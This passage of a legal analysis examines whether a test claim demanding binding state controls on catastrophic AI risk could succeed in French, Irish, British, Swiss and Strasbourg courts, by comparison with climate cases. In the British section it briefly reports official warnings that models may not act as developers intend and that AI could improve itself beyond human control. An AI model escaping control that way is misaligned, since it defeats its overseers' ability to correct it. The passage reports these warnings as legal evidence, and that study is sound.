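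The association would then have to rewrite its request. The court would have no jurisdiction to order an AI statute. If the association asked instead for "adequate binding controls" and left their content to the government, it would be asking judges to order the state to determine a policy, and French judges ruled in 2023 that they cannot do this. Leaving the content open helped Urgenda in the Netherlands. A French court can also issue an open-ended order, as in Grande-Synthe, but in that case the law had already fixed the result the state had to achieve. No French or EU law fixes a maximum level of catastrophic risk from AI.

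The association could rely on Articles 2 and 8 ECHR, which French judges can apply directly. It would still have to show that the lack of controls clearly breaches those articles and that particular administrative measures would certainly help.

#### A refused decree

The government could impose some controls on AI without a statute. In *Labonne* (1919), the Conseil d'État upheld a national system of driving licences created by decree, because the head of state could regulate public safety throughout the country without parliament's authorisation. The prime minister now holds that power. An association could ask for a decree requiring, for example, that operators of power grids and hospitals test frontier models before giving them control of equipment. The government would answer that it has the power but no duty to issue such a decree, and that EU law already governs AI products.

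A claim would be much stronger if parliament had passed an AI law that depended on a decree the government never issued, because judges would be enforcing a choice parliament had already made. The government must adopt implementing decrees within a reasonable time, and judges can order it to do so by a deadline.

#### An authority without powers

Under the EU's AI Act, member states must give their supervisory authorities enough staff, money and technical means. If a French authority had no specialists able to examine AI systems, an association could ask the responsible minister to provide them and then challenge the refusal. The 2023 rulings would help, because they allow judges to consider the resources the state ought to have as well as those it has. But if the authority lacked a power that only parliament can grant, such as a power to fine companies, the dispute would again be about the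 failure to introduce a bill.

The association would also gain less than it wanted, because the European Commission supervises frontier developers. A better-equipped French authority would mainly check how companies use AI in other products and services.

### The test claim as a suit for fault

Claimants who sue for fault must first send the state a demand for compensation. They must then prove a fault, harm that is certain, and a direct link between the two. The test claim fails on harm because nobody has died yet. Claimants cannot rely on ecological damage instead, because the Civil Code's provisions on it protect ecosystems and the benefits people draw from them, not human life in general.

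The residents might claim compensation for anxiety. In March 2025, the Paris administrative appeal court ordered the state to compensate 11 people who feared serious illness from chlordecone, a pesticide once used on banana plantations in the French Caribbean. They had produced detailed personal evidence, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, and the state appealed to the Conseil d'État. People who fear an AI catastrophe may be just as anxious, but they have no comparable exposure to prove, and almost anyone could make the same claim.

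An association could ask for one euro for harm to the interests it defends, as the climate and pesticide associations did. To award it, the judges would have to find the state at fault. That finding would be close to the declaration in the test claim, which French administrative courts do not normally grant by itself. But the association would have to identify a legal duty that the state had breached, and failing to pass a statute is unlikely to count as a breach. The Conseil d'État has accepted since 2007 that the state may owe compensation for a statute that violates a treaty. Claimants could try to extend this to a failure to legislate, but they would need to show harm that had already occurred.

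Plaintiffs would do better to challenge a deficient assessment procedure. The pesticide associations succeeded because companies needed approval from a French agency, EU law told the agency how to assess products, and its own experts had criticised its methods. But French law has no such approval procedure for frontier models. The government set up INESIA, an institute for evaluating AI, in early 2025 without giving it any power to regulate.

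The nearest equivalent would be an assessment that a French public body must carry out before using AI in its own work, for instance in a hospital or an emergency service. If the body relied on tests that its own specialists considered obsolete, an association could ask it to change them and challenge a refusal without waiting for an accident. The association could also claim damages if the system had already harmed someone.

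## Ireland and the United Kingdom: judicial review and its limits

A French court can treat a minister's silence as a refusal and annul it. Claimants in Ireland and the United Kingdom can also write to a minister and challenge the answer in court, but a judge will rarely find the answer unlawful unless a statute required the minister to act. Both countries have climate statutes, which campaigners have used to overturn government plans. On AI, Ireland relies mainly on the EU's AI Act, and the United Kingdom has no statute for frontier models.

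### How judicial review works

A claimant needs a judge's permission to bring a judicial review, which Irish lawyers call leave. In England, a judge reads the papers and decides whether the claimant has an arguable case with a realistic prospect of success. A claimant who fails can try again at a short oral hearing and then apply to the Court of Appeal. Both countries normally allow three months from the decision, and English claimants must also act promptly within that time. According to Brick Court Chambers (2025), the High Court in London refused permission in 2025 to a group opposing a major infrastructure project, partly because the group had acted too slowly.

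The grounds of review are fairly narrow, and the judge does not ask whether a minister chose the best policy. In a 1984 case about trade unions at GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, Lord Diplock sorted the grounds into illegality, irrationality and procedural impropriety. A minister acts illegally by misreading or exceeding a legal power, and irrationally by making a decision that no sensible person could have made. Skipping a legally required consultation is an example of procedural impropriety.

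All of these grounds require a decision to review. When a minister approves a plan, the judge can read the officials' briefing, compare the plan with the statute behind it and quash it. None of this is possible when there is no policy, and the common law puts ministers under no general duty to have one. Refusing a request for a policy is unlawful only if the minister had a duty to agree or misused a power to agree.

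To have standing on these ordinary grounds, English claimants need a "sufficient interest", and judges usually accept that a serious campaign group has one. Costs may deter an AI association more, because the loser normally pays the winner's lawyers. Environmental claimants' liability is capped, usually at £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for an organisation, under rules the UK introduced to comply with the Aarhus Convention. An AI claim would not qualify, and in other public interest cases a judge can cap costs only after granting permission for the claim to proceed.

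### Ireland: a plan too vague for its statute

Ireland's 2015 climate act set a goal of a low-carbon, climate-resilient economy by the end of 2050 and required the government to publish plans for reaching it. The government adopted its first National Mitigation Plan in July 2017. Friends of the Irish Environment, a campaign group, applied for judicial review of the plan and lost in the High Court. The Supreme Court took the appeal directly, and on 31 July 2020 seven judges unanimously quashed the plan.

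The government had argued that the plan was a statement of policy and therefore not justiciable (not for judges to decide). Chief Justice Frank Clarke answered that parliament had turned part of the policy into law. Ministers could choose the measures, but whether the plan met the act's requirements was a legal question. The act required the government to specify measures for the whole period to 2050, in enough detail for an interested member of the public to judge whether the plan was realistic. PILA's *Irish Supreme Court quashes Government's climate action plan* (2020) quotes the judgment as finding that the plan fell "well short of the level of specificity required". The government had to write a more detailed plan, though not necessarily a more ambitious one.

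The association had also argued that the plan violated the rights to life and bodily integrity in the Irish constitution and the ECHR. According to the University of Victoria's summary of *Friends of the Irish Environment CLG v. The Government of Ireland*, the judges held that the association had no standing to claim these rights because a corporate body has no life or body to protect. Irish law makes an exception where the people affected cannot realistically sue for themselves, but nothing had prevented individuals from bringing this claim. The judges also declined to recognise an unwritten constitutional right to a healthy environment, which they considered too imprecise.

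In *The Supreme Court's ruling on the government's climate plan*, the law lecturer David Kenny was optimistic because the judgment left room for claims by people whose own rights are at risk. The named residents are therefore indispensable to the test claim. In the Bonaire case, the Dutch court let the association sue but not the residents. An Irish court hearing the same rights arguments would probably do the reverse.

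#### What is left without the 2015 act

Friends of the Irish Environment won because ministers had not done what the 2015 act required. Without that act, the same vague plan would have been lawful. No statute prescribes what Ireland's national AI strategy must contain, so a claimant could show that the strategy hardly deals with catastrophic risk and still have no ground of review.

A claim can fail even when it rests on a statute. Parliament strengthened the climate act in 2021, and the association then challenged the government's 2023 plan. The High Court dismissed the case because the new plan had "considerably more detail" than the one quashed in 2020 (Echo Live, *High Court dismisses challenge to 2023 climate action plan*). The Court of Appeal held that the association had not proved a breach. In July 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a further appeal. The association wants to establish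 how far ministers must quantify, justify or explain their measures (Law Society Gazette, *Climate-plan challenge goes to Supreme Court*, 2026). If it wins, future claimants will be able to demand better reasons, but only under a statute that requires a plan.

Residents who sue Ireland over AI would have to rely on Article 40.3 of its constitution, which obliges the state "by its laws" to protect every citizen's life from unjust attack "as best it may". The reference to laws suits a complaint about missing legislation. However, "unjust attack" fits a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen better than an accident, and "as best it may" gives the state considerable latitude. Ireland's 2003 statute incorporating the ECHR adds little, because the duty it places on state bodies does not extend to parliament.

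The residents could at most hope for a declaration. In *TD v Minister for Education* (2001), the Supreme Court overturned an order requiring the government to build secure units for troubled children by fixed dates. The majority held that judges may order ministers to carry out a policy only in exceptional circumstances, where the state has clearly disregarded its constitutional duty. Such disregard would be hard to show if the government applies the EU's AI Act and has even a thin strategy.

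### What the Human Rights Act leaves out

The United Kingdom has no written constitution on which a court could base such a declaration, so plaintiffs would have to rely on the Human Rights Act 1998. Three sections of that Act largely bar the test claim.

Section 6 of the Human Rights Act makes it unlawful for a public authority to act incompatibly with a right in the ECHR. Under subsection (6), an act includes "a failure to act", but not a failure to introduce a proposal for legislation in Parliament or lay one before it, or a failure to make primary legislation (Acts of Parliament). Section 6 also excludes both Houses of Parliament from the definition of a public authority. Ministers therefore do not breach the Act by declining to propose an AI bill, and Parliament does not breach it by declining to pass one.

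Under section 7 of the Human Rights Act 1998, only a victim of the unlawful act may bring a claim, and "victim" has the same meaning as in Article 34 ECHR. An association can have a sufficient interest to argue that a minister misread a statute but lack standing, in the same case, to argue that the minister violated the right to life. The Strasbourg Court now accepts associations as applicants in climate cases, but British judges have yet to decide whether an association concerned with AI could sue on the same basis.

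Section 4 of the Human Rights Act lets the higher courts declare that a provision of primary legislation is incompatible with the ECHR. The provision stays in force, and Parliament need not change it. Courts can make this declaration against a statute that leaves people out, as the Supreme Court did in 2018 because the Civil Partnership Act excluded different-sex couples. But a court can only make a declaration about an existing provision, and the UK has no AI act.

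Oddly, residents could ask for a declaration against a weak AI act but not against Parliament's failure to pass any act at all. In Germany, by contrast, complete inaction by parliament allows a complaint about an omission.

The exclusion in section 6(6) does not expressly cover a failure to make secondary legislation, the detailed regulations that ministers issue under powers in an existing act. If ministers had a power to regulate AI developers and refused to use it, residents could argue that the refusal was a failure to act under section 6. The government would reply that many regulations must go before Parliament in draft, and that such a draft is a proposal for legislation.

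### Two carbon plans and a refused rights claim

The Climate Change Act 2008 set a binding emissions target for 2050 and created a system of five-year caps on emissions, called carbon budgets. Section 13 requires the responsible minister to prepare policies that the minister believes will enable the UK to meet those budgets. Friends of the Earth, the legal charity ClientEarth and the Good Law Project have used section 13 to defeat two successive government plans in court.

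In July 2022 the High Court ruled on the Net Zero Strategy. Officials had calculated that the measures they could quantify would deliver about 95 per cent of the cuts needed for 2033 to 2037, but they had not told the minister how much each policy would contribute. He therefore could not assess whether the plan would work or how to close the gap. The judge ordered a fuller report to Parliament. He rejected a separate argument that human rights required a stricter reading of the act.

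The government published a replacement in 2023, and the same groups challenged it. In May 2024 the court held that the minister had assumed every policy would deliver its full savings, without enough information about the risk that some would fail. The government had to prepare another plan. In both cases Parliament had fixed the total, and the judges asked only whether the minister had a proper basis for thinking the policies would reach it.

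#### Plan B Earth

In 2021 the campaign group Plan B Earth and several individuals asked the High Court for almost exactly the remedies sought in the test claim. According to the judgment in *Plan B. Earth (R on the application of) v The Prime Minister*, they wanted a declaration that the government was violating their rights by not taking effective measures to meet its climate commitments. They also wanted an order requiring the government to put in place, with appropriate urgency, a legal and regulatory framework sufficient to meet those commitments.

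The case never got past the permission stage. A judge refused permission on the papers, as Francis Taylor Building's *Permission to Challenge Government's Alleged Failure to Tackle Climate Change Refused* (2021) reported, and Mr Justice Bourne refused it again after an oral hearing that November. He pointed out that the 2008 act and the policies made under it already gave the country a framework for dealing with climate change. He also objected that the claimants were using the Paris Agreement's temperature limit to test compliance with the right to life. According to Plan B's *High Court rules right to life claim unarguable*, they were in effect asking him to enforce a treaty that Parliament had not incorporated.

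He was also not convinced that any of the claimants was a victim under section 7, according to Freshfields' *English court rejects again a request to judicially review*. The law firm adds that he distinguished Urgenda in passing, because Plan B was not attacking the framework itself. The claimants sought permission to appeal, but a Court of Appeal judge refused it in *R (Plan B Earth & Ors) v Prime Minister & Ors* (2022), calling the ruling "commendably thorough".

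AI claimants could answer one of these objections better than Plan B could, because Britain has no framework for frontier AI that a judge could point to. Article 2 requires such a framework, so its complete absence would normally be the best possible evidence of a breach. But the absence of a statute, which strengthens the Article 2 argument, also makes section 6(6) relevant.

The residents would be no better off on the other two objections. No treaty sets a limit on AI risk, so they would not be asking the court to enforce an unincorporated treaty, but they would also have no measurable standard. They would find it at least as hard as Plan B's young claimants to show that the danger affects them personally.

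### Two parliamentary reports and a letter to the Prime Minister

Claimants would have plenty of official evidence of what the state knows. On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* after an inquiry that lasted more than a year and included ten sessions with witnesses. The committee found the law on AI "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate regulation, and thought developers could too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. It called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

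Two of the committee's findings would directly help the test claim. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), says that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block a release that poses unacceptable risks. The AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates frontier models, has no statutory power and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. But the committee concentrated on discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition, which are very different from mass loss of life.

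*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published two months later by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is more relevant. It lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of any definition of acceptable risk and of any power to halt the deployment of a model. It also observes that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside the UK's jurisdiction, which the government would cite against the claimants.

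The government should have answered the Joint Committee by 14 November 2026 but had not done so by 1 December, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). Claimants could not sue over the delay, because the deadline is a matter between ministers and Parliament. Ministers want an international agreement before any dedicated domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026) reported that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, feared a national law could cut Britain off from the newest models.

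#### Using the reports in court

Claimants can make only limited use of a parliamentary report as evidence, because Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 forbids courts to question proceedings in Parliament. In *Office of Government Commerce v Information Commissioner* (2008), the High Court held that a tribunal should not have relied on a select committee's opinion, because the other side could not dispute it without questioning Parliament's proceedings. The claimants could use the Joint Committee's report to show that ministers received a warning on a certain date. But they would need their own expert evidence to prove that the law is inadequate, because they could not ask the judge to adopt the committee's conclusion on that point.

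The AI Security Institute's letter of 29 November 2026 to the Prime Minister avoids this drawback because it comes from within the government. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's leaders knew of no way to ensure a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. The next day the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned of "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human control (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

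After that, the government could hardly deny that it knows of a serious danger, and a judge would have little reason to treat the risk as fanciful. But the Prime Minister's announcement also lists measures that the government would cite as proof that it takes the danger seriously, including another £500 million for testing frontier models and for cyber defence.

Official criticism does not make a policy unlawful either. In *R (Friends of the Earth Ltd) v SSEFRA* (2024), the claimants challenged the national programme for adapting to climate change, which the government's statutory advisers had assessed as falling far short of what was needed. The High Court rejected their claims under the Climate Change Act 2008 and Articles 2 and 8 ECHR. Section 6(6) of the Human Rights Act 1998 also excludes failures to legislate, and it makes no exception for ministers who know about the risks of AI.

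### Promises and powers a court could review

British judges will sometimes hold ministers to a promise under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, but the promise must be clear and free of relevant qualifications. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models. By October 2025 the consultation on a bill was running late, according to evidence published by the UK Parliament. A year later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the government would legislate "wherever necessary".

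None of this would support a claim asking a court to order legislation. Narayan's wording leaves ministers to judge what is necessary, and courts treat manifesto pledges as political. In 2008 the businessman Stuart Wheeler argued that the government had promised a referendum on a European treaty. The High Court found no such promise, and added that ordering the government to introduce a referendum bill would interfere with Parliament's proceedings.

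A promise to consult is a better basis for a claim. In 2007 the High Court ruled for Greenpeace because ministers had promised the fullest public consultation before deciding on new nuclear power stations and had then held an inadequate one. If ministers clearly promised to consult on frontier AI and then settled their policy without doing so, an association could bring a similar claim. If the claim succeeded, the association would get a consultation, but ministers could still decide against binding controls afterwards.

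The most promising target for judicial review is not yet law. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with regulations and a consultation to follow (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. Smith opposes the clause, partly because Britain depends on foreign models, and cites research finding that 7 per cent of model releases reached the UK later than the US or not at all. An earlier amendment would let ministers order companies in critical sectors to stop using a supplier on national security grounds, according to Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block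 risky tech suppliers*. At the end of November the government was still promising to pass the bill.

Once ministers have such a power, judges can review a refusal to use it, because the refusal is a decision under a statute. Ministers must use a statutory discretion to serve the purposes for which Parliament granted it, and they may not renounce it. In the *Fire Brigades Union* case of 1995, the home secretary had announced that he would never bring a statutory compensation scheme into force and would run a cheaper one instead. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that this was unlawful because Parliament had obliged him to keep considering whether to bring the statutory scheme into force, but it did not order him to start the scheme.

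An AI association could follow that example by asking ministers to require safety tests of models that run parts of the electricity grid or the health service, then challenging a refusal that ignored the AI Security Institute's warnings. For the argument under Article 2, it would need a co-claimant with an obvious personal stake, such as someone who depends on a ventilator at home and would die in a long power cut. In the adaptation case, Friends of the Earth sued with a man who had lost his home to coastal erosion and a wheelchair user vulnerable to heatwaves (Local Government Lawyer, *High Court dismisses challenge over Government climate change plan*). The judge granted permission on three grounds but dismissed the claim.

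If the AI claimants won, the minister would have to reconsider the request, this time addressing the right questions, and might refuse it again for better reasons. The case would also concern only cyber security in essential services, a small part of what the test claim covers.

In its original form, the test claim would almost certainly fail at the permission stage. A judge would hold that section 6(6) excludes the complaint about missing legislation and that no British court may order ministers to introduce a bill. That decision would not bind the Strasbourg Court, which can hold the United Kingdom responsible for Parliament's omissions as well as ministers'. Claimants have to exhaust only remedies that could help them, so they could argue that the gap in the Human Rights Act lets them apply to Strasbourg without first bringing a hopeless claim in the British courts.

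## Switzerland and Strasbourg: from an administrative request to the KlimaSeniorinnen judgment

AI claimants who lose in London or Dublin could complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, but that court also restricts who may sue. Its leading decision on the point began in November 2016, when an association called KlimaSeniorinnen ("senior women for the climate") and four older women wrote to the Swiss government demanding stronger action on climate change. The government declined to consider the request, and two Swiss courts upheld the refusal. On 9 April 2024, the Strasbourg court ruled in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* that Switzerland had failed to protect the association's members and had denied the association access to a court. It declared the four women's own complaints inadmissible.

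### Asking for a ruling under Article 25a

Swiss administrative courts normally review formal decisions, and a government that does nothing has not made one. Article 25a of the Administrative Procedure Act lets anyone with an "interest worthy of protection" ask a federal authority to stop or undo an unlawful "real act", or to declare it unlawful. A real act is official conduct that changes the facts but not anyone's legal position, such as a police stop or a public warning. The authority answers with a formal decision, which the applicant can appeal.

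The article mentions only acts, but the Swiss Federal Supreme Court confirmed in *1C_37/2019* (2020) that it also covers an authority's failure to act if the authority had a specific duty to do so. The act or omission must affect the applicants' own rights with some intensity and in a way that sets them apart from the general public. Swiss judges use these conditions to exclude suits brought purely in the public interest.

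The women wrote to the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, and to the environment department and two federal offices. They wanted ministers to prepare new legislation that would cut emissions by at least 25 per cent by 2020 and 50 per cent by 2030. They also asked for action under existing law, which required a 20 per cent cut by 2020. For example, they wanted officials to check the cantons' reports on emissions from buildings. As a fallback, they asked for a declaration that the authorities' omissions were unlawful.

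### Three refusals

The environment department rejected the request in April 2017. It reasoned that the women wanted general rules to reduce emissions worldwide, that such rules did not affect any individual's legal position, and that the women could use their political rights instead.

The women had argued that heatwaves kill women over 75 more often than other people. In *A-2992/2017* (2018), the Swiss Federal Administrative Court pointed out that heat also endangers small children, that ticks and mosquitoes will carry disease to new areas, and that thawing permafrost causes rockslides. The court concluded that climate change harms everyone in one way or another, so older women had no closer connection to the matter than the general public.

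The Federal Supreme Court dismissed their final appeal in May 2020, mainly because it found that the state's omissions did not yet threaten the women's lives seriously enough. It cited the IPCC's estimate that warming would reach 1.5°C around 2040, and inferred that the world still had time to stay "well below" 2°C, the limit in the Paris Agreement. The judges recommended political means, such as a petition or a popular initiative to amend the constitution. Neither court decided whether the association could sue.

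The residents in the test claim would be in a weaker position, because they do not even belong to a group that AI endangers more than others. Germany's Constitutional Court, by contrast, let the Neubauer complainants proceed although countless other people faced the same danger. A Swiss court could also repeat the argument about timing and cite experts who think catastrophic AI systems are decades away.

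### Article 190 and the Dutch ban

Article 190 of the Swiss constitution requires courts to apply federal acts and international law, even when a federal act violates the constitution. Article 120 of the Dutch constitution has a similar effect, since it bars judges from reviewing whether statutes are constitutional. But Swiss judges may review a federal act and say that it is unconstitutional, though they must still apply it. They can also refuse to apply unconstitutional cantonal laws.

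In both countries, treaties offer a way around the restriction. Article 190 sets no order of precedence between federal acts and international law. In a 1999 case about confiscated Kurdish propaganda, the Federal Supreme Court gave the ECHR precedence over a federal act, and it has generally done the same for human rights treaties since.

The Swiss constitution also has an advantage over the Dutch one because its Article 10 protects the right to life. AI claimants could invoke that right against ministers and officials, and would need the ECHR mainly to attack a federal act. The women lost because they could not satisfy Article 25a, not because of Article 190's ban on constitutional review, so a Swiss AI claim would probably fail before a court had to consider that ban.

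### The four women in Strasbourg

People who fear future harm qualify as victims under Article 34 ECHR only in highly exceptional circumstances, and they need "reasonable and convincing evidence" that a violation is likely to affect them personally. That standard goes back to a 1995 decision on complaints by people in French Polynesia about nuclear weapons tests.

The Court thought the ordinary rules would let almost everybody bring a climate case, since everyone has an interest in avoiding the danger. It therefore set two conditions for individuals, a threshold it called "especially high". The applicant must be intensely exposed to harm from climate change, and there must be a pressing need to protect that person individually because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate.

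None of the four women met the test for victim status. Three had described how heatwaves affected their health, but the judges thought that public measures and the women's own reasonable precautions could relieve the effects. The fourth had asthma and had never seen a doctor about the heat. The judges held that belonging to a vulnerable group was not enough.

A pending case may show whether anyone can meet the test. Mex Müllner, an Austrian whose multiple sclerosis gets worse in hot weather, could become the first person the Court recognises as a victim of climate change, according to Jezebel's *Can You Sue Your Nation for the Effects of Climate Change?* (2026). A ruling in his favour would encourage AI claimants to look for a resident with a specific medical dependence, like the ventilator user who could join a British claim. Such a ruling would do little to help healthy residents who fear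 a catastrophe that could kill anyone.

### The association

The Court does not normally let an association complain about harm to health. It can make an exception when an association represents people who cannot act for themselves. In 2014, for instance, it let a Romanian organisation complain on behalf of a young man who had died in a psychiatric hospital.

For climate cases, the European Court of Human Rights created a broader rule. An association can represent people affected by climate change if it

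- is lawfully established in the country concerned or has standing to act there,
- has a dedicated purpose, under its statutes, of defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, which can include protecting them against climate change, and
- is genuinely qualified and representative to act for people who face specific threats to their lives, health or well-being.

The judges also consider whether the association is non-profit, how it is run, how many members it has, and whether granting it standing would serve the proper administration of justice. The people it represents do not have to meet the test for individual victims. KlimaSeniorinnen had more than 2,000 members, with an average age of 73. The judges granted it standing partly because no Swiss court had examined the individual women's claims.

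### The breach of Article 8

The Court examined the association's complaint under Article 8 alone. It doubted whether the shortcomings in Swiss policy were life-threatening enough for Article 2 to apply, but left the question open. Article 2 would have required a threat to life that was serious, genuine, sufficiently ascertainable and fairly close in time. Claimants in an AI case would find that test hard to meet, so they should also plead Article 8, as they should in the Netherlands.

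Under Article 8, the judges gave states little discretion over whether to pursue climate protection and what goals to set, but wide discretion over the means. A state must set a date for carbon neutrality and quantify the emissions it may still produce before then, through a carbon budget or an equivalent method. It must also adopt intermediate targets, keep them up to date and show that it is meeting them.

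Switzerland fell short on several of these points. It had cut its emissions by an average of about 11 per cent between 2013 and 2020, although its own law required a 20 per cent cut by 2020. Voters rejected a new climate law in a 2021 referendum, and the law in force when the Court decided the case had no targets for 2025 to 2030. Switzerland had not calculated a national carbon budget, and argued that there was no established method for doing so. The judges said they could hardly imagine an effective framework without some quantified limit. They did not accept the referendum as an excuse, because a state is responsible for gaps in its laws however it makes them.

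This last point would help AI claimants against a government whose parliament or voters had rejected an AI bill. The requirement to quantify is harder to apply to AI, because the judges relied on the Paris Agreement and the IPCC's reports to decide what states had to measure, and AI has no equivalent. Claimants could still use the older principle that rules must fit the level of risk.

### The breach of Article 6

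Article 6 ECHR gives people access to a court in disputes over their civil rights, which include the right to life if national law recognises it. The dispute must be genuine, and its outcome must be directly decisive for the right.

The Court held that Article 6 did not cover the association's demands for new legislation, because the article does not entitle anyone to a court that can overrule parliament or compel it to pass a law. Article 6 did cover the complaint that officials were not carrying out existing law. On that complaint, the judges found that the Swiss courts had "not engage[d] seriously or at all" with the association's action. The Swiss courts had ignored the question of its standing and, without properly examining the scientific evidence, had relied on there still being time to limit warming.

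This part of the judgment can oblige a national court to hear a claim. An AI association could use it if officials failed to enforce an existing safety law and the courts dismissed the association's complaint without considering it. But most of the test claim is for controls that do not exist yet, and the Court held that Article 6 does not cover such demands. The Court allowed an exception where national law already lets individuals challenge a statute directly in a constitutional court. Article 6 could therefore support a German complaint, but it would not require the United Kingdom to create a similar procedure.

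Two older Swiss cases, *Balmer-Schafroth* (1997) and *Athanassoglou* (2000), show a further difficulty. People living near nuclear power stations wanted a court to review the plants' operating licences. The Strasbourg Court held that Article 6 did not apply because they had not shown that the plants exposed them personally to a serious, specific and imminent danger. In *Athanassoglou*, it thought that the residents' real objection was to nuclear energy itself, and that this was a matter for democratic politics.

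In KlimaSeniorinnen, the judges relaxed the imminence requirement for future harm that is "real and highly probable (or virtually certain)" unless the state acts. Many people who worry about AI believe that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies strict rules. A government would say that a suit based on this belief resembles the nuclear cases, because a small chance of disaster does not meet the "highly probable" standard.

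### Judge Eicke's dissent

All 17 judges agreed that Switzerland had violated Article 6. Sixteen found a violation of Article 8, and Tim Eicke, the British judge, dissented. He thought the majority had gone beyond the permissible limits of interpretation by creating a new right to protection against climate change and widening the rules on standing. He would have relied on Article 6 and perhaps on the procedural side of Article 8, such as public participation in decisions. He also feared that the judgment would give people false hope that courts could solve the problem, and that governments would spend time on lawsuits instead of climate policy.

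The majority answered that the Convention must be interpreted in the light of present conditions and states' commitments under other treaties. Once a policy affects people's Convention rights, it is a matter of law as well as politics. The majority accepted that courts cannot replace the work of parliaments and governments, but saw a serious risk that politicians would neglect future generations, who have no say in today's decisions. It also left states to choose their own measures.

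Eicke's objections would have more force in an AI case. The majority answered them by relying on treaties that European states had ratified and on science that the Swiss government did not contest. A court that recognised a right to protection from frontier AI could not answer them in the same way, and would have much less to use in defining what the right requires.

### Would the rule on associations extend to AI?

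The judgment contains arguments for both sides, and much of the Court's reasoning fits AI well. The Court said that people may need an association to challenge complex official decisions, a point that dates from a 2004 case about a Spanish dam and that Swedish claimants could also cite. It also noted that failures in climate policy lie mostly in general laws, which affect the whole population, and that too narrow a test for who counts as a victim could prevent courts from reviewing even obvious failures. A lack of controls on frontier AI would also be a gap in general law, and no resident could easily show that it threatened them more than anyone else. If the Court also refused to hear associations, nobody could bring a complaint until after a disaster.

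But the Court explicitly tied its rule to climate change, and AI claimants cannot rely on all of its reasons. The UN climate convention calls climate change "a common concern of humankind". Nearly all members of the Council of Europe have joined the Aarhus Convention, and a survey for the case found that most of them generally let associations sue over the environment. No treaty or survey shows similar agreement about associations that campaign on AI.

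The Court also stressed the interests of future generations. Extinction would concern them too, but people who expect an AI catastrophe within a few years mainly fear for people alive today, most of whom can vote. Greenhouse gases also come from ordinary activities such as heating and farming, while only a few companies develop frontier models. A government could argue that AI is more like a dangerous factory, to which the Court's ordinary rules apply.

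The European Court of Human Rights has already refused to extend its new rule on associations' standing to pollution. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (January 2025), residents and five associations complained about decades of illegal waste dumping near Naples. According to Strasbourg Observers (2025), almost 3 million people lived in the area. The Court found a violation of the right to life without requiring proof that the waste had caused each applicant's illness. But it held that the associations could neither claim to be victims nor represent their members. ClientEarth's *Victim or not* concludes that the Court limited the wider standing rule to climate cases. Opinio Juris' *Not a Leg to Stand On* (2025) argues that *KlimaSeniorinnen* and *Cannavacciuolo* have made the law on standing more uncertain.

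Claimants in an AI case could distinguish the Italian case because the residents there could sue for themselves, and some won. Individuals would probably fail in an AI case, so excluding associations would leave no one able to complain. This is a good argument, but accepting it would require the Court to extend an exception that its judges have recently limited. A chamber of seven judges would probably refuse, so the claimants would need to persuade the Grand Chamber, which hears the most important cases.

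### Which state to sue, and where to begin

On the same day as the KlimaSeniorinnen judgment, the Court rejected a complaint by six young people from Portugal against their own country and 32 others. They argued that emissions from all 33 states contributed to the heat and wildfires that endangered them. The Court explained in its press release, *Grand Chamber decision Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), that only Portugal had jurisdiction over them under the Convention. It also rejected the complaint against Portugal because the applicants had not brought a case in the Portuguese courts.

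The first part of this decision means that someone living in Austria could not complain to Strasbourg that France was failing to control a French AI developer. They also could not complain there about the United States or China, which are not parties to the Convention. That person could complain only that Austria was failing to protect people on its own territory, for instance by letting hospitals and power companies use unsafe foreign models.

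Austria could not defend itself just by saying that other states were responsible, because KlimaSeniorinnen, like Urgenda, holds each state to its own share of the responsibility. But the claimants would have to identify measures within Austria's power that could reduce the harm.

European governments could also point to the EU, which makes much of the law on AI. The EU is not a party to the Convention, so nobody can bring a complaint against it in Strasbourg. Under a 2005 ruling about an aircraft that Ireland had impounded, the Court presumes that a member state has respected the Convention if it did only what EU law required. A government could invoke this presumption if the EU's AI Act prevented it from adopting stricter rules, but not where the Act left it a choice.

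Plaintiffs also have difficulty getting cases heard in the EU's own courts. In September 2026 its General Court declined to consider whether the EU's 2030 climate targets complied with EU environmental law, according to CAN Europe's *EU Court rejects 2030 climate targets case* (2026).

The second part of the Portuguese decision shows the risk for British claimants of skipping their own courts on the ground that the Human Rights Act excludes failures to legislate. The young people had argued that suing at home was pointless, but the Court wanted national judges to have the first opportunity to decide. Doubts about a remedy do not excuse claimants from trying it. It would be safer to bring a British claim first and argue the Convention rights in it. If the claim failed, the claimants would have four months from the final decision to apply to Strasbourg.

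### Assessing a danger before approving it

In 2016 Norway granted companies licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Two environmental organisations and six individuals objected that the government had not first assessed the emissions from burning the fuel, much of it abroad. The Court ruled on their complaint in Greenpeace Nordic in October 2025.

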